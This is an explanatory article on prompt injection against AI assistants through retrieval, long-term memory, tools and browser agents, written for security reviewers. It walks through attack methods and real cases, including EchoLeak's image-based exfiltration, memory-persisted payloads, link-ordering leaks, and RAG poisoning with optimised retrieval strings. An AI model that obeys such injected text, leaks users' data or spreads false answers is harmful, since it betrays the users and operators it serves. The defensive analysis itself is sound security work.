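# Prompt injection through retrieval, long-term memory, tools and browser agents: where it enters, what it can do and how it persists

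## How text that a model reads can become an instruction it follows

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The attacker writes text that, when the model reads it, leads the model to do something neither its operator nor its user asked for. The name dates from 2022, when a typical system had a single user typing into a text box. Assistants now search document collections, keep notes about their users, call other programs and open web pages, so much of what they read comes from people the user has never met. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party who slips malicious instructions into a conversation between a user and an AI.

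Security researchers distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker controls some or all of what goes into the input box. In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content that somebody else's assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. The planted text is called the payload. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter gets a corrupted score, even though the candidate never accesses the recruiter's system and the recruiter types nothing unusual.

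### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Software converts all the messages in a chat into a single token sequence before the model processes any of them, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Control tokens mark where each message begins and which role (such as user or assistant) it belongs to. Each developer chooses its own convention for these markers, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents quite different marker sequences for the same role in different model families.

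OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models shows a complete prompt for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The prompt is a single string that opens with a system message giving the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. A developer message then contains an instruction to be friendly and descriptions of three functions the model may call, followed by the user's question. The model writes a line of reasoning and a request to run the weather function, then stops. The application runs the function, adds the result to the end of the string under a short header with the function's name, and sends the entire string back for the model to continue. An assistant with more components adds more text to the same string, such as passages from a document index, saved notes about the user or the text of an open web page. All of it has to fit in the context window, the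 text a model can take into account at one time.

The guide also ranks the roles, with system messages first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. An instruction hidden in a weather report returned by a tool should therefore carry no weight. Outsiders normally cannot forge the role markers, because the application inserts them. But nothing forces the model to follow the ranking. It learns to do so by training on tasks where instructions of different trust levels conflict, and OpenAI reports that this training makes models more robust to injections in tool outputs. The training does not guarantee that a model will follow the ranking, and how reliably it does so has to be measured.

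Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal representation of a passage's role depended far more on how the passage sounded than on its label. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers had determined the internal representation, the probe would have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, it gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that they were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output.

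Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. They kept the request the same and varied the text around it. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts when the request registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% when it registered most strongly.

Newer models do resist plain injections. In a smaller test by the same researchers, a simple fake user command extracted the file in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memory of familiar attacks, which would help little against unfamiliar ones. Their probe results fit that explanation, but they probed only models with downloadable weights and left larger ones to future work.

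### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Software engineers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Livshits and Lam give an example in *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis*. A web form asks for a user name, and the program inserts whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and in this example gets back every user's record.

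The remedy is the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database compiles it before receiving the visitor's text. That text can't change the structure of the compiled command, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up. Programmers can still forget to use prepared statements or use them wrongly, but using them properly prevents this kind of injection.

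David C argues that language models have no place for such a boundary, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A database's grammar determines what counts as a command, but a language model processes the operator's rules and a stranger's email with the same computation, and any token in either can change the probability of later tokens. Role markers are the closest equivalent to a placeholder, and the measurements above show how far they fall short.

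Better markers would not solve the whole problem. A database can look up a name without regard to what it means, whereas an assistant that summarises an email has to let the email's meaning shape its output. Sometimes the user even wants outside text to direct the model, as when someone asks an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide. The system then has to work out which outside text may direct it and for what purpose, which it cannot determine from syntax.

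For these reasons David C prefers to class the model as a confused deputy, the established term for a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes a language model as "inherently confusable". It therefore advises designers to limit the harm a misled model can do, and to consider not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable. The argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove that no remedy can exist; the post claims only that complete mitigation may never come. OpenAI is not much more hopeful. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging". Some designs partly restore the separation between instructions and data outside the model, and those belong with the system-wide safeguards.

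### Instructions and falsehoods

Text can cause harm without containing an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, treats malicious data as a route of attack separate from indirect prompt injection. Its examples include a harmful software package and a false value in a financial transaction. If an outsider has altered the account number on an invoice, an agent asked to pay it will follow the user's request and send the money to the wrong person. A filter that looks for injected instructions would miss the fraud because the invoice contains none, but checking the account number against a trusted record would catch it.

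Real attacks often combine instructions with false claims. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email read like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring. It told the assistant to submit an employee's details to a compliance system and falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to do so, which made the instruction more plausible. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI concludes that detecting such an email amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

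### What the components read, write and can do

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by first fetching relevant texts and placing them in the model's context. The system typically stores an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the system fetches the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's. It reads whatever the index holds. In its basic form it writes only the answer, but other people and programs add to the index, possibly including outsiders.

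Long-term memory is information that an assistant saves in one session and uses in later ones. A session is one conversation or task with a fresh context window. The memory may hold the user's preferences, facts from documents, or a record of earlier actions. The assistant both writes and reads it, so a bad entry can outlast the page or email it came from.

Tools are functions that the model can ask the application to run. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information by searching or reading files, from execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, usually over several steps. Tools also add text to the prompt, because the model has to read their names and descriptions, which a third party may have written.

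A browser agent reads web pages and can click, type and submit forms on them, often while logged in to the user's accounts. On many sites, this lets it do most of what the user could. Kim and colleagues rate web agents as particularly exposed to indirect prompt injection and to exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, because these agents process arbitrary content from all over the web.

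### Sources, sinks and persistent stores

To compare such different components, security researchers borrow terms from taint analysis. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) dates the technique to the 1970s. The analyst labels data from outside the program as tainted, along with everything the program derives from it. The analysis then flags any tainted data that reaches a dangerous operation, or sink, without passing a check. In Livshits and Lam's database example, the web form is the source of the tainted data and the database command is the sink. Their tool, which looks for such paths without running the program, found 29 security errors in nine large open-source applications.

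*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) adapts the terms "source" and "sink" to agents. It defines a source as any tool that may return attacker-controlled content, such as memory retrieval, and a sink as any tool that may have a security-relevant effect when the agent calls it. Slightly wider definitions are more useful for a whole assistant. A source is any place from which text that an outsider can write enters the model's context, and a sink is any output or action through which a misled model can do harm. The answer on the screen is also a sink, since a link in it can send the user to a fraudulent site without any tool call. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both a source and a sink. An agent that reads strangers' emails but cannot send anything out is much less useful to an attacker, so a security review begins by mapping the routes from sources to sinks.

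A persistent store is anything the system writes and later reads: a document index, a memory, a skill (a saved routine for some kind of task) or an instruction file. It is a sink when the system writes to it and a source when the system reads from it. In one test case from Cai and colleagues, an attacker's document causes an agent to save a confidential financial forecast. Three days later the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the saved forecast and copies its figures into the report. The retrieval looks ordinary if a monitor covers only the second session.

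The terms also apply to language models, but the tracking is harder. In a conventional program, a label can follow a value from variable to variable. A model, however, may paraphrase a passage so that none of the original wording remains, or the passage may change which tool the model calls without leaving any trace in the call. Cai and colleagues therefore look for similarity of meaning and test whether the agent would still have made the call without the suspect text.

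### What Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models before similar products had launched. They gave it tools to search, view the user's current web page, fetch a URL, read and send email, consult an address book, and keep notes in a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared content, so no request reached a real system.

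In one demonstration, an email contained a payload that led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the payload to them, as a computer worm would. In another, the payload led the assistant to save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when it followed the payload again. This payload was harmless and made the assistant talk like a pirate. In a third, the assistant fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server each time the user made a request.

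The researchers also tested two real products. Hidden text on a web page led Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, to draw personal details out of a researcher playing a journalist. Bing Chat then urged the researcher to open a link containing a code based on the name it had learned. The payload specified the goal but not how to persuade the user. Other payloads made Bing Chat misreport search results, such as by denying that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger applications.

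These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but give little idea of how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues report no success rates. They remark that their payloads often worked on the first attempt, but they were testing the models of early 2023. To avoid planting payloads on the public web, they ran the Bing Chat tests on local files that the assistant read through a browser sidebar.

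Their choice of components is less dated. The paper already discusses poisoned document collections, and current assistants have memory, email and address books like the mock application's. The sidebar read the page but did not operate it, so it did roughly half of what a browser agent does. The largest gap is third-party tools. The researchers described the mock application's tools to the model themselves, so they had no reason to test a tool whose description carries the payload. Kim and colleagues now list this as a separate route of attack.

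## Mapping where untrusted text enters, where it is kept and where it can do harm

A reviewer can map an assistant in four steps: list the sources and who can write to each, list the persistent stores and what can write to each, list the sinks and the private data each can reach, then trace the routes between them. The reviewer should make these lists before considering any particular attack, because starting from published attacks will reveal only the routes that somebody has already used. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, similarly recommends tracing the path from untrusted context to a requested action, then finding the independent boundary that limits the action's effect.

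Suppose a consulting firm gives each employee an AI office assistant that answers questions, summarises mail, sends messages and looks things up on the web. The map for this assistant starts with nine entries.

| Component | Role | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Source | Anyone who has the employee's address can write to it |
| Shared documents | Source | Colleagues can edit them, and so can some clients |
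| Web pages | Source | Anyone who runs a site or can post on one |
| Calendar invitations | Source | Anyone can send one, with a description of any length |
| Document index | Store | Holds passages from shared documents and summaries that the assistant files; all employees' assistants search it |
| Long-term memory | Store | The assistant writes it; it loads in every session of that employee |
| Answer window | Sink | Shows advice and links, and loads images |
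| Outgoing email | Sink | Can reach any address |
| Web requests | Sink | Open pages and submit forms, including orders |

### Sources and stores

Who can write to a source depends on its actual permissions, which often don't match its intended use. The firm's shared documents look internal, but clients can edit some of them. Business software can also carry a stranger's text into a company's internal systems. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a flaw that security researchers found in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025. The payload arrived through a web form for potential customers, Salesforce filed it as a sales lead, and the agent read it when an employee asked about that lead.

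For each store, the reviewer has to identify the processes that can write to it as well as the people. No outsider has permission to edit the office assistant's memory or index. But the assistant saves notes to its memory and files summaries in the index after reading emails, web pages and invitations, so text from any of these sources can end up in both. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, assume an attacker who cannot access the store directly and relies on the system's normal operation to save something there. They count memory, files and the state that connected applications keep as stores. Reviewers can easily overlook the applications, because customer records and calendar entries do not seem like part of the assistant.

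The risk from a store also depends on when the system reads it and for whom. Xie and colleagues distinguish information that loads by default from information that enters the context only after a search, a file access or a tool call. A bad entry in the office assistant's memory reaches every later session of one employee, while a bad passage in the index can reach anyone in the firm whose question retrieves it.

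### Sinks and the private data within their reach

Automatically loaded images are probably the least obvious sink. A server can log everything in the web address requested from it, so an address can carry data out. When a chat window displays an image, the browser requests it from whatever address the model wrote. If a payload has led the model to put a client's name in that address, the attacker receives the name as soon as the answer appears. A link can carry data the same way, but only if the user clicks it. OpenAI uses Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT would transmit information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

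Tools that only fetch information can leak it too. The agent in the note-taking product Notion had a web search tool that also accepted addresses, and in 2025 a researcher used it to send out a client list. A subtler case from July 2026 involved the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude chat assistant, which could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links each stood for a letter, and Claude opened them in an order that spelled out details from its memory. According to Willison, the attack recovered the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a tool labeled "read-only" is not a sink.

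Outgoing messages include email, chat posts, document comments and calendar invitations. They can leak private data or spread injected instructions to other people. Even a message sent only to the user can leak data. In May 2026, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message and could disclose download links to the user's files.

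Submitting a form or making a purchase can commit the user to something as well as disclose data. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The firm's rules permit the supplier and the amount, so a spending limit wouldn't prevent the renewal, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The guide recommends working out the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make another decision. It is useful to record this effect for every sink.

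The office assistant cannot run code, but many agents can, and code execution tends to make other sinks reachable. A command can read any file and contact any server that the account running it has permission to access. In a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, the file-reading tools could not open a file of credentials, so the model read it with a system command. The reviewer should record what the account can do and ignore restrictions that apply only to the agent's other tools.

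A write to a store is a sink when it happens and becomes a source when the system later reads the text back. It is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the system and nobody sees an odd message. The answer window is also a place where harm can occur without anything being sent out, since the user may act on a false answer. Microsoft gives a hypothetical in which a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and, weeks later, commits millions to a supplier that an assistant recommended.

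The reviewer lists the private data that could be in the model's context when it uses each sink. For the office assistant, the list is the same for all three sinks: the employee's mailbox, the firm's documents and the assistant's memory. Requiring approval for outgoing email does not shorten the list. The OpenAI guide points out that approving a message does not undo a read of sensitive data or block other permitted ways for data to leave.

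### Tracing and counting the routes

Within one session, text from any of the four sources can affect any of the three sinks, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 routes. Text can also be saved to memory and reach a sink in a later session, which adds 12 delayed routes. The document index adds another 12, for a total of 36 if each route uses at most one store. In general, a fully connected system with S sources, K sinks and P stores has S × K × (1 + P) such routes. Payloads that move from one store to the other before reaching a sink add 24 more routes here, so the reviewer should also note whether the assistant can copy text between memory and the index in either direction.

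Turning off memory would remove 12 routes, as would blocking web requests, and refusing calendar invitations would remove 9. These counts are only a rough guide to what each change would achieve, because the routes are not equally dangerous. Anyone can email the employee, but only a few clients can edit a shared document.

Some apparent routes also turn out not to exist. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives an example of three agent tools that would look the same in a list of sinks because they contain the same command-running operation. The first passes the agent's input to the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the agent cannot influence what runs. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values.

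Cui's program searched 67 code repositories of real agents and found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations. It found evidence of a link from a source for 41% of them and signs of a possible guard for 13%. The other 59% may still be unsafe, because the program follows values mainly through nearby code and cannot detect permissions that exist only when the system runs. Cui also assembled reproducible evidence on 22 behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and guards prevented the other 20 from counting as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. These 22 are too few and too selected to estimate how common vulnerabilities are, but they suggest that a reviewer should look for guards before reporting a sensitive operation as a vulnerability.

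For an agent, the tracing has to cover the model as well as the code, because most of the office assistant's routes pass through the model. Cai and colleagues audit such routes after the agent has run. Before deployment, a reviewer has to assume that anything in the context can influence any tool the model may call, and can rule out a route only when something outside the model blocks it.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

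In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an automatically loaded image. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailbox, files and Teams chats. The researchers named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) explains each step of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

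Only an organisation's employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email them. The attacker's email was worded like instructions to the employee who received it, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. The email covered many routine workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it when the employee asked about one of them. It could stay in the mailbox until then.

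Copilot retrieved the passage into the same context as the employee's chat history and internal documents. The payload instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and build it into a web address. Ravia calls this a scope violation because text from outside the organisation directed the use of data from inside it.

Microsoft had two safeguards at the sink. The first removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it failed to recognise some valid ways of writing them. The researchers then used an image instead of a link, so that the employee would not have to click. The second safeguard, a content security policy, listed the domains from which the browser could load content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and a Teams service would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then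 sent a request to the attacker's server with the data in the address. The payload also included an instruction not to cite the email, which removed a clue the employee might have noticed.

Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's entry, rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and records that an attack needed neither privileges nor any action by the user. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, but did not have to open the email. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, so the evidence is a demonstration against a real product, with no known theft.

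Other companies' lists of approved destinations have failed in similar ways. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the Agentforce researchers registered it and received the leaked data. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Cowork could by default contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own service. Willison recounts how researchers at Prompt Armor got the agent to upload files there to an account they controlled. For every approved destination, the reviewer needs to know who can read the data sent there and whether the server forwards requests.

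Microsoft's defences include deterministic rules that block known leak methods without relying on a model's judgement (Microsoft, 2025). These rules cover only methods that somebody has found. In June 2026 the company published another flaw that could let an attacker extract information from the same product (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

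Tracing 36 routes takes time, and many people who connect tools to an assistant will never do it. Two quick tests from 2025 require checking only which abilities a system combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. A system with all three is open to data theft. The system attacked in EchoLeak had all three, and so does the office assistant. A single tool can also combine them. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports filed by strangers, access private repositories and publish changes.

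Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three, usually the ability to send data out. Vendors have generally done the same when fixing individual flaws. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. This makes data theft harder but doesn't prevent injected instructions from distorting an answer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

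- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The name comes from a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, programmers should combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

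Meta applies its rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer can drop A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, drop B by giving it no access to real data, or drop C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Dropping A is difficult because spam and private messages sit in the same inbox and must be told apart, as mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on a security weblog, points out. The sender's address helps, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.

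Meta's rule improves on the trifecta mainly by including state changes. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instruction without leaking anything. Willison objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although untrustworthy input plus the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer must decide which systems matter.

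Human approval is a weak fallback if people approve too readily. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in a programming session, and only 13.6% refused it. Meta also cautions that users may confirm a warning blindly.

Model resistance has improved since both tests appeared. Anthropic published an evaluation in which Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models in the programming tool Claude Code, with its automatic action checks on, and none succeeded. This is strong evidence of resistance in those scenarios, and it shows that having all three abilities does not make every attack easy. The attack routes remain, however, and Willison doubts that such checks could stop a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent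 to run.

### Harm that arrives in a later session

Both tests look at what an agent can do at one time. Meta counts properties "within a session" and treats each new session as a new start, but that assumption can fail when the agent has a persistent store. Suppose the firm gives the office assistant no private data and no way to send anything while it reads calendar invitations. A stranger sends an invitation claiming that financial reports should also go to an outside accountant, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the firm. Two weeks later the employee asks it to email the quarterly report, and the assistant also sends the report to the attacker. This second session involves private data and outgoing email but no new text from a stranger, so a reviewer who checks the sessions separately finds no more than two of the three properties in either.

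Private data can also leak in a later session. Meta's rule allows an agent to browse the internet and then switch to internal systems, provided it can no longer communicate. If it can still write to memory after the switch, a payload already in its context can lead it to save confidential figures, which a later session can send out. Whether the rule forbids this depends on whether saving a memory counts as changing state. mbgsec guessed that Meta did not mean to include the agent's internal state, but argued that including it would be crucial for agents that keep notes.

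Delayed attacks succeed often enough in experiments that the map should include them. Xie and colleagues tested 486 cases on an agent with memory, files and tools. The agent first handled a request containing the attack. The researchers then ended the session, kept only the stored state and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session. Across five models, 41.9% of attacks succeeded, meaning that the system stored the planted content, retrieved it and then behaved as the attacker intended. The models included the small Llama-3.1-8B and none of the strongest available in late 2026, so the figure may not apply to current products.

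A stored instruction can also look harmless until the right sink is available. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing when the later task was only to draft an email. In a follow-up where the task was to draft and send it, the data leaked in 11 of the 17 runs whose memory held an unqualified forwarding rule and in none of the other 23. The follow-up also gave the agent more material to write about, so it cannot show that permission to send caused the leaks. Still, testing only the drafting task would have missed them.

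Both tests can catch these cases if the reviewer counts a store as untrusted whenever outside text can reach it. Reading the office assistant's memory then gives a session property A, and writing to it counts as C. But the memory loads in every session, so every session that handles private data and sends email would need supervision. If the firm recorded where each entry came from and what it was derived from, it could restrict only the sessions that load something from outside. That record has to stay attached when the assistant summarises an entry or copies it into the other store. Otherwise, the stranger's claim about the accountant will later appear to be the firm's own.

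## Securing document retrieval

The document index can affect more people than the office assistant's other store because every employee's assistant searches it. But a planted passage has no effect until the search returns it, so the danger depends on how the search chooses passages.

### From a document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a RAG system ingests documents by collecting the files and extracting their text, then splits each one into passages, or chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between large chunks, which can bury their main point, and small ones, which can cut a statement off from the context that gives it meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, which the system stores with the text.

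When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares the question's list with each chunk's. The usual score is cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

$q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ is the embedding of the chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths, on the bottom, means that only their directions affect the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

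The system keeps the k chunks with the highest cosine scores. The score does not depend on who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. Many systems then reorder these chunks with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each chunk. The application puts the selected chunks into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

Suppose an employee asks about the deadline for travel claims, k is 3, and the best legitimate chunks score 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66. A planted chunk that scores 0.31 never reaches the model, whatever it contains. One that scores 0.74 comes first and pushes out the chunk at 0.66. A planted chunk only has to score above 0.66 to be retrieved, but the attacker usually can't find out this threshold because it depends on the firm's own documents.

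### The retrieval and generation conditions

A planted text therefore has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must return the text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. For any one question,

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{output changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

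An attack's success depends on both whether the search returns the planted text and whether that text controls the model's output. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question, the search always returned them, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of questions. Texts optimised only to control the model's output succeeded on 2% of questions, because the search never returned them.

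The PoisonedRAG attack was designed to meet both conditions. For each of 100 factual questions, a language model wrote five short passages supporting a false answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The researchers made the passages match the question and added them to the 2,681,468 texts of Natural Questions, a dataset built on Wikipedia. The system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, even though the researchers had no access to the retriever.

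This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model, PaLM 2, is long out of date and the set-up favoured the attacker. The search returned five texts per question, nearly all of them planted, so the model had little other information to use. But the planted texts contained false statements and no instructions, so a model that ignores every injected command could still repeat the false statements.

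Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one text per question rather than five. The text presents the correct answer as outdated, which can lead the model to discount the legitimate passages retrieved with it. On Natural Questions, four OpenAI models gave the attacker's answer 85 to 97% of the time, compared with 52 to 69% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is rarely difficult.

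Zhang and colleagues also tried using a language model to detect malicious texts. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. Adding more correct passages to the context cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

*ToxicRAG* (2026), a later single-text attack, outperformed CorruptRAG in 11 of 12 dataset and model combinations and tied in the other, even though the search often ranked the older attacks' texts higher. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that a high search rank alone does not make a text persuasive to the model.

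### Getting an injected instruction into the results

Injected instructions are less likely to be retrieved than false facts. A command addressed to a model doesn't resemble an answer about travel claims, so its embedding is usually far from that of a question about them. Many researchers avoided this problem by placing the payload directly in the context, or by having the user ask about the "latest email" and making that email malicious.

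Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the search itself with 100 ordinary questions from each of 11 public benchmarks, whose collections range from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They planted one text per question and counted an attack as successful at this stage if that text was among the top five results. The search never returned an unoptimised payload.

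The researchers then optimised a short string of tokens attached to the payload to bring the embedding of the combined text closer to that of the expected question. With ten tokens or fewer, the search returned the planted text almost every time on most benchmarks. On two harder benchmarks, the rate typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens. On a collection of financial questions, the attack almost always worked against all eight embedding models they tried, including commercial ones. Using a commercial model cost between $0.21 and $0.76 in fees per target question.

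To optimise these strings, an attacker needs access to the target's embedding model or a good substitute. Strings optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while strings optimised on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model private may slow an attacker down, but many firms use the same few commercial models, so an attacker could often guess the right one.

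A large index is not necessarily safer. Chang and colleagues found no link between the number of documents and the attack's success, which depended instead on how closely the legitimate documents matched the question. On one of the harder benchmarks, the fifth-best legitimate document scored as high as 0.82 when the attack failed, against an average of 0.75 when it succeeded. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which expanding the collection did make them less effective. The two findings are compatible if the added documents were relevant to the target questions. For the consulting firm, the most exposed topics are probably those on which it has written little, such as a new client or a rare procedure.

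In an end-to-end test, Chang and colleagues used a mailbox from the public Enron email collection and ten questions its owner might often ask, and planted one malicious email per question. In a system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents, an agent ran a script that sent out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent with the same kinds of tools did so in only 2 to 4% of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the script never saw the email and trusted the script because it came from another agent.

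GPT-4o is an old model from 2024, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often current assistants would run such a script. The retrieval results depend less on the language model's age, because the search selects passages before the model reads them.

### What splitting and reranking change

Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, and they acknowledge that both might weaken the attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reranking and splitting documents into chunks. At the smallest chunk size tested, the best chunk of a document planted by the PoisonedRAG attack had a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity score. The rerankers ranked passages that directly answered the question higher, and many older attacks did much worse after reranking.

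An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for these steps kept 81% of its similarity at the same chunk size. *Confundo* (2026) also describes how to train a text generator to produce text that survives ingestion. Splitting may be an even weaker obstacle than these numbers suggest, since Zou and colleagues originally aimed for passages of about 30 words, which many systems would leave whole. A reranker is worth having because it improves answers, and it will stop some careless attacks, but a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a security boundary.

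### How long a planted document lasts

A planted document can affect every matching question from every user until someone removes it, with no further work by the attacker, whereas a malicious web page affects the sessions that open it. Suppose employees ask 60 questions about travel claims over 20 working days. If the search returns the planted passage for 80% of them (48) and the passage changes half of those answers, one upload produces 24 wrong answers. They appear in different users' sessions, so people may not notice a pattern.

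Deleting the file ends the attack only if the index also removes the file's chunks and any summary the assistant made from them. New legitimate documents can push a planted passage out of the top results, but a differently worded question may bring it back. The same applies to an assistant that searches its long-term memory by similarity.

### Controlling who can add documents

All these attacks begin when an attacker gets a document into the collection. *DenialRAG* (2026), which describes another single-document attack, evaluates five defences that all operate after the document has been planted. Restricting who can add documents works earlier and does not require anyone to recognise an attack.

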